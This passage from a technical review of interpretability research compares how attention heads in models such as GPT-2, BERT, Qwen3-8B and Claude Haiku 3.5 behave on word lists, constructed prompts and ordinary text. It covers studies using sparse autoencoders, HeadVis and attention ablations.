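The six heads spread their attention over many tokens, so no single word changes the total much. Gibson measured the totals on one ordinary text and reused them for others. Each word's contribution then depends only on the word and its position, and the combined output of the six heads is a weighted sum over the surrounding text. The first MLP layer takes this sum as input. Neuron 704, for example, responds to Commonwealth English. The words "favour", "colour" and "London" raise its input, while "favor", "color" and "Texas"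 lower it.

On 1,000 random web texts, the approximation's predictions of what the six heads contributed to such neurons had a median correlation of 0.9485 with the true values and left a median of 14% of the variation unexplained. The errors were larger for texts with an unusual share of function words. Three of the heads attend more to these words, to varying degrees, so the number of them nearby changes how much attention remains for everything else. In a passage from the Bible, the method consistently underestimated the heads' contribution to a neuron that responds to religious texts.

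These results support testing first-layer heads with bare words, but not decoding the results with the unembedding. Gibson measured the heads' effect on neurons in the next MLP layer, where hundreds of small contributions add up to information about dialect or topic. A word-list test puts all the attention on one word and is read as a prediction of the next word, so it could give an accurate row for "colour" without showing that the head helps identify British spelling. Gibson also tested only six heads, all with broad attention, and always used "the" as the attending word.

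### Late layers: context directs attention

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small suppressed words almost as often on real text as in the weight-based test, but that comparison excluded words the head attended to only weakly. A study of a newer model shows how much can depend on whether late layers attend to a word.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment in which He, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, to repeat a name from its prompt. They used 100 names in five prompts. One prompt lists an apple, a mouse, a person and a flute, then asks for the person's name. They blocked the other words from attending to the name but let the final position, where the model answers, attend to everything. They blocked each link by setting its attention weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the weights on all other words unchanged at that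 step. Blocking it before the softmax would redistribute the lost attention among those words.

The model then output a different version of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell", almost half the time. With two of the five prompts, its output often didn't refer to the right person. When the task was to pick out "Nobel" from the list above, the output was "Mouse". In these two prompts, attention in the late layers from the final position to the name had fallen sharply. When the researchers restored that attention to its normal level, almost all the outputs referred to the right person again.

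The cut could not have changed the vector at a one-token name, because later words can't affect earlier positions in a left-to-right model. The heads' weights were also unchanged, so every head would have received the same copying score with and without the cut, even in a test that used the name's actual vector from the prompt. The cut changed the information at other positions, and this changed how strongly the late layers attended to the name.

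Letting the other words attend to the name in only two early layers, 5 and 6, substantially improved exact copying in both prompts that had failed. But these words usually didn't store the name themselves. When He and colleagues blocked only the final position from attending to the name, nearly all the answers were wrong.

The exception was adding a fitting profession after a name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", which produced substantially more correct answers, although most were still wrong. Mismatched professions didn't help, and "a human" barely did. The vector at "physicist" therefore sometimes contained enough information for the model to recover a particular physicist's name. A late head that attends to "physicist" could then help produce "Einstein". Testing the head on the word "physicist" alone would give no reason to expect this.

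He and colleagues also limited the layers in which the final position could read the name to windows of 8, 10 or 12. The model never produced the right person when the window was in its first half. The most successful windows included layers around the 20th or close to the end, with weaker results around the 24th. A high copying score for an early head in this model would therefore be poor evidence that the head moves the name to the answer. The researchers excluded examples from this part of the study if blocking the other words from reading the name already led to a wrong name or a garbled answer, so the results describe the easier cases. They also tested groups of layers rather than individual heads, and used only one model.

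### Two informal tests by one researcher

Two blog posts by Chris McCormick, who writes machine-learning tutorials, appear to directly compare bare words with words in a sentence. In *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, he tested "couch", "dog", "run" and "happy" on the first four layers of BERT, an older Google model that processes text in both directions. He multiplied each word's raw embedding by a head's QK matrix and searched the vocabulary for the closest embeddings. The results suggest which words the head would attend to from the input word, not what it would output.

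For "dog", head 2 in the first layer returned "hot", "watch" and "guard". On further words, it returned "disk" and "flash" for "drive", and "round" and "periodic" for "table". These look like words that come before the input in compounds and set phrases. But for "elephant" it returned mostly word fragments, and many other heads returned BERT's special tokens, which mark things such as the start of a text.

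In a later post, *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick ran GPT-2 small on "The baseball player hit a home run", with a start token in front. He decoded the QK and OV halves of every head at every word and found few meaningful results on the QK side. Most of the attention went to the start token, and the attention, QK words and OV words rarely all made sense together. In one case where they did, several tokens attended to "player" in head 5.10. The QK words included "teammates", and the OV words included "athlete" and "injury".

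The posts do not show that context removed the patterns found with bare words, because they also differed in their models, words and layers. In the second post, McCormick applied layer normalisation to the vocabulary and hid lists dominated by very common or very rare tokens, a filter that he suspects sometimes removed real patterns. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of readable lists. The first post also includes a GPT-2 test, but on a different sentence, about a senator, and only at its last word.

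The baseball sentence also shows how easy it is to see an effect of context where there is none. For "home", the QK side of head 0.0 returned "pitchers", "baseball" and "Cubs". These words fit the sentence, but the head is in the first layer, where no other word has yet influenced the vector at "home". As McCormick recognises, the head would return much the same words in a sentence about buying a house. Head 0.8, also in the first layer, returned "mortgage" and "investor" for the same word.

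Head 11.3, in the last layer, is a better candidate for an effect of context. Its OV output resembled baseball words at nearly every position, regardless of the word there. Testing a sentence on another topic would show whether the output changes with the subject. McCormick warns against drawing firm conclusions from such lists. No token in his sentence attended to another through this head, so the baseball words could have had little effect on the model's predictions.

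### A test that isolates context

To separate the three effects, a researcher can put the same word in several sentences and measure each head with its attention free and then fixed on the word. "Salt" could appear in a recipe, a chemistry lesson and a report about icy roads, at the same position each time and always after a start token. For each sentence and head, the researcher calculates four values, which match the rows of the example at the start of this section:

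1. The bare word's vector, passed through the OV matrix and decoded.
2. The vector at the word in the sentence, decoded in the same way with the attention fixed at 1.
3. The second result multiplied by the head's actual attention to the word.
4. The head's whole output with its attention free.

The change from the first value to the second comes from what earlier layers added, the change from the second to the third comes from attention, and the change from the third to the fourth comes from other words. All four values need the same final normalisation divisor. The researcher should report logits as well as ranks, because the second and third values always give the same ranking and ranks alone would not show the effect of attention.

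Only the head under test should have its attention fixed, because fixing attention in earlier heads as well would change the word's vector and mix two of the effects. The position from which the head attends also matters. Elhelo and Geva compared restricted with normal attention in this way, but they read each head's output at the word itself. A head that copies "salt" only when a later word makes it relevant would look inactive at "salt", so the third and fourth values should come from several later positions.

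Repeating the test with "sugar" in the same sentences shows how much of the fourth value each sentence would produce without "salt". If the second value is high in every sentence but the third is high only in the recipe, the head can copy "salt" in any of them, but only the recipe causes it to. If the second value is high only in the recipe, the copying depends on what earlier layers have added to the word.

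## What heads do on ordinary text

A list of common words is a narrow sample of what a model reads, so a label that fits a head's behaviour on the list may not fit its behaviour on other text. Several studies have therefore examined heads on a broad range of text. They mostly find that a head does show the labelled behaviour, but that it also does other things or that the behaviour is one case of a wider pattern.

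### The same neuron in different datasets

Early work on neurons showed that the theme a neuron seems to respond to can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence and treated each of its 768 entries as a neuron. For each neuron they studied, they looked for a common theme in the ten sentences from a dataset that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags.

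Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 different themes. Two annotators both saw a theme in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions in the same space, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear theme in a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that sentences from the four datasets lie in separate regions of the vector space, and that neighbouring sentences tend to be alike. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in Italy are all in the Alps, and the ten northernmost in Chile are all near the Atacama Desert. Each list has an obvious theme, but neither theme is what "north" means. The annotators may also have imagined some of the themes, since one recorded 23 themes for 40 directions and another recorded 40 themes for 25 directions.

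The neurons did carry some meaning that was consistent across datasets. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets. By chance, this would happen 1.7% of the time in one dataset and almost never in all four. Such a trend spans the whole range of activations, so the top ten sentences may not show it.

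The same illusion can mislead anyone who names a theme after reading a head's decoded words, although scored tests with a random baseline are less vulnerable. Drawing text from several sources also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied attention heads together with neurons that predict a particular next token. For each neuron, the prompts that activated it most strongly came from at least two parts of the Pile. But the paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

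### Assigning sparse features to heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer in GPT-2 small to describe all 144 of the model's heads (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*). Each autoencoder broke each output vector into a sum of learned directions, called features. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active, depending on the layer.

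Kissane and colleagues trained each autoencoder on the compressed 64-number outputs of a layer's 12 heads, joined into one vector. Every feature direction therefore divides into 12 parts, one for each head. If $d_{i,k}$ is head $k$'s part of feature $i$, the head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For example, if one head's part has a length of 3 and the other 11 parts each have a length of 1, that head's share is 3/14, or 21%. For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares, looked at the text that activated them, and noted what they had in common.

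In layers 0 to 3, most of these features responded to single tokens or pairs of adjacent tokens. The features in layers 4 to 9 were more abstract and included families of related verbs, phrases that give reasons, and relations of time and distance. Layers 10 and 11 still had some complex features, such as ones for counterfactual statements, but the last layer mostly made grammatical adjustments and completed pairs of words. The survey also found heads that move prepositions, which a list of nouns would miss.

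Early heads look much more readable on ordinary text than in vocabulary decoding. Elhelo and Geva found few clear patterns in them, whereas Kissane and colleagues judged 77% to 97% of the features they sampled in each of layers 0 to 3 to be interpretable. The difference probably comes from the method. The text that activates a feature can make its meaning clear, even if the unembedding turns the feature's output into nonsense.

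For 14 of the 144 heads, the top ten features were all closely related, so Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. This estimate is rough. Ten features are a small sample, so a head whose top ten features agree may still have other roles. A head may also be wrongly counted as doing several tasks if the person reading its features missed a theme they share.

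The researchers checked one polysemantic head, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and completes the random-looking strings at the end of web links. They wrote a set of prompts for each task and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 reduced performance the most on both sets.

Using a separate set of prompts for each task matters because, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, removing a polysemantic head shows that the head is important but not which of its functions the model needed. The same paper states that polysemanticity appears to increase with model size. Elhelo and Geva's survey suggests otherwise, since labelled heads in the Llama models combined different categories of relation less often than those in GPT-2 xl.

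### Two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Whether a head does one task or several depends partly on how one describes the tasks. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind of head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024. The paper's tool, also called HeadVis, shows where a head attends across a large sample of text. It can also split an attention score or an output into contributions from sparse features.

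Earlier research had identified an early head that helps the model work out the width of a line of text. At the end of a line, the head attends back to the previous newline. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that the head also often attends from the later part of a long word to the earlier part when the tokeniser splits it, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It does the same for split years, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776.

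Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so these three behaviours might be one. To check, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues treat this as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. A stronger test would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and show that together they reproduce the original, which nobody has yet done for this head.

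When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The examples and the feature contributions had both suggested that the range extended to 1999. A test with ten years between 1700 and 1980 would have given this incorrect range a perfect score.

A standard word-list test would miss both of the newly found behaviours, because it leaves out words that split into several tokens. Even a perfect score on a suitable list would be little evidence of what else this head does. A neuron can write in only one direction, so its output alone doesn't give later layers enough information to identify which of its meanings applies. Because a head can write in many directions, it can keep unrelated behaviours separate, and its output for one kind of input may show no sign of what it does with another.

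The other head came from Anthropic's earlier work on multiple-choice questions, where it picks out the correct answer. Its strongest examples in ordinary text included a dialogue between two speakers and a text classified by sentiment, but no multiple-choice questions. Principal component analysis gave a continuous cloud with no clusters.

Luger and colleagues think these are all cases of one broad behaviour, in which the head finds content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. In every example they examined, the OV circuit copied what was stored at the attended token, but the QK circuit varied in which features it matched. For a multiple-choice question, it matched a feature for "about to give an answer" with one for "correct answer". Other texts activated entirely different features that fitted the same template.

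The researchers tested whether the head treats these features alike by passing the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looking for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, although these were almost unrelated to one another in the residual stream. When they did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

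This is reasonable evidence that the head has a single behaviour, but the researchers are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they can't test the idea systematically because they have no description precise enough to predict where the head will attend. A broad label such as "copies relevant content" is hard to disprove, since almost any copied word is relevant to something.

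### One behaviour in several heads

A label can also attribute to one head a behaviour that several heads share. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Head 1.1 attends to the previous token more than any other head in its layer, so most researchers would call it a previous-token head. But it gives that token only about 60% of its attention on average, and it also helps attend to punctuation, newlines and other tokens that mark boundaries in a text.

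The researchers split each of the model's weight matrices into many simple parts. They trained the parts so that the model needs only a few of them for any given text and still works when almost any combination of the others is removed. Removing one part of the query matrix sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in head 1.1 and in every other head in the layer that had attended strongly to them. The previous-token behaviour therefore belongs to a component shared by several heads.

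It also seems normal for heads in larger models to divide their attention among several operations. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens. It excluded attention to sinks and sorted the rest by the operation it served. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention.

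This share depends on how finely one divides the operations, and an attention weight doesn't measure how much a head writes to the residual stream. Leaving out the sinks was justified, however, because in the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens damaged predictions more than switching the head off.

### How strong examples and short labels mislead

Tools for browsing heads usually show the strongest examples first, which can hide what a head does most of the time. Suppose a head does two things in a sample of a million positions. At 1,000 of them it completes a web link and writes a vector of length 10. At 200,000 it copies a preposition and writes a vector of length 4. The lengths add up to 10,000 for links and 800,000 for prepositions, but the 20 strongest examples are all web links.

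In BERT, the most unusual 1% of Quora questions, those furthest from the rest, filled 48% of all the places in the top-ten lists. Removing these questions did not remove the illusion, so they can't be its only cause.

Random samples avoid this problem, but the researcher still has to decide which positions to count. Gould and colleagues studied their successor head on random passages, where some of the head's benefit came from copying repeated words. But there was almost no copying among the positions where this head helped predict the correct token more than any other head did.

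Feature labels have the same problems because people and programs usually write them from the examples with the strongest activations. Kissane and colleagues tested one label across a feature's whole range of activations. The feature, in a two-layer model, seemed to predict "board" after a word that "board" had followed earlier in the text. Strong activations almost always fitted this description, but some weak ones did not. The researchers also searched a million tokens for places where the pattern occurred but the feature did not activate. They found 68, and in each case "board" was clearly not the right prediction. This is good support for the label, but few labels are checked so thoroughly.

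Automatic labels can miss the relevant property. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, two parts of the query matrix respond mainly to tokens that come just after the first token of a text, but the automatic labels missed this. A labeller that compares the words in its examples can easily overlook where in the text they occur.

Labels for whole heads also depend on definitions. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, the head attends to "B" and copies it. Researchers often look for such heads by measuring attention on exact repeats, but this misses looser versions. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". It matches the two words by sound and copies the line break. On a word list, it would look like any other copying head.

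*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* assigns roles to heads using the inputs of the task it studies, rather than reusing the roles that earlier researchers gave to heads in Pythia. The reason it gives is that a head's role depends on the input. Under another definition of induction, 86.9% of the labels stayed the same. Cho and colleagues object more broadly to the usual practice, in which researchers choose a task, find the heads that matter for it, and name the heads after the task.

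### What narrow tests can isolate

Narrow tests are useful because the researcher can change one thing at a time, which is hard to do with ordinary text. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, which look redundant. Based on the heads' features, Kissane and colleagues suspected that head 5.1 needs at least two matching tokens before it continues a sequence, while head 5.5 needs only one. They tested this on random tokens with repeats of different lengths. When the repeat grew from one token to two or more, head 5.1's attention to the expected token rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7. Head 5.5's attention was already about 0.7 with one token.

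The difference also held on real text. The researchers took passages with at least two matching tokens and replaced one, leaving only one match. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. A word-list test could not have separated the two heads this way, because they differ in when they attend.

Another experiment corrected an account based on a narrow test. In the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal represents. Kissane and colleagues found that it records whether the name came before or after "and" in "Mary and John". In the original run, they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from other sentences. When those sentences had new names and extra text but kept the order around "and", the model retained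 93% of its preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

The strongest case for narrow tests is a head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Luger and colleagues could not understand from its behavior on ordinary text. It attended mostly between places, people and sports teams. In one passage, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is more closely associated with. This suggested that the head might attend between things that don't belong together.

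The researchers then entered their own sentences. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has HeadVis pages for open models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, where anyone can compare a head's label with examples. But the open-source version of HeadVis doesn't let users enter new sentences.

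Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking a city at random would find the foreign one 20% of the time.

The head's weights explain how it does this. A country and its own cities have somewhat similar vectors in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys. After subtracting the average query and key, the researchers found a similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head therefore lowers attention to cities in the country, which leaves the foreign city as the best match.

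On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places. The 98% figure applies to one type of sentence and doesn't measure how often the head behaves this way in general.

Further work explained one confusing example from ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". The later head responded to that information rather than to the word itself, so a test on the bare word "a" would leave it out.

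The researchers tested this explanation by changing the country and measuring the attention to "a" again:

| Place named in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low values for Zambia and Lusaka fit the idea that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together. Being foreign explains only part of the original 0.87, because the median for the other countries shows that most foreign countries attended to "a" far less than "Ivory" did. In the made-up sentences, the head attended to the city that didn't fit, but here it attended from the country that didn't fit. Luger and colleagues regard both as cases of a broader behaviour that they have not yet fully described.
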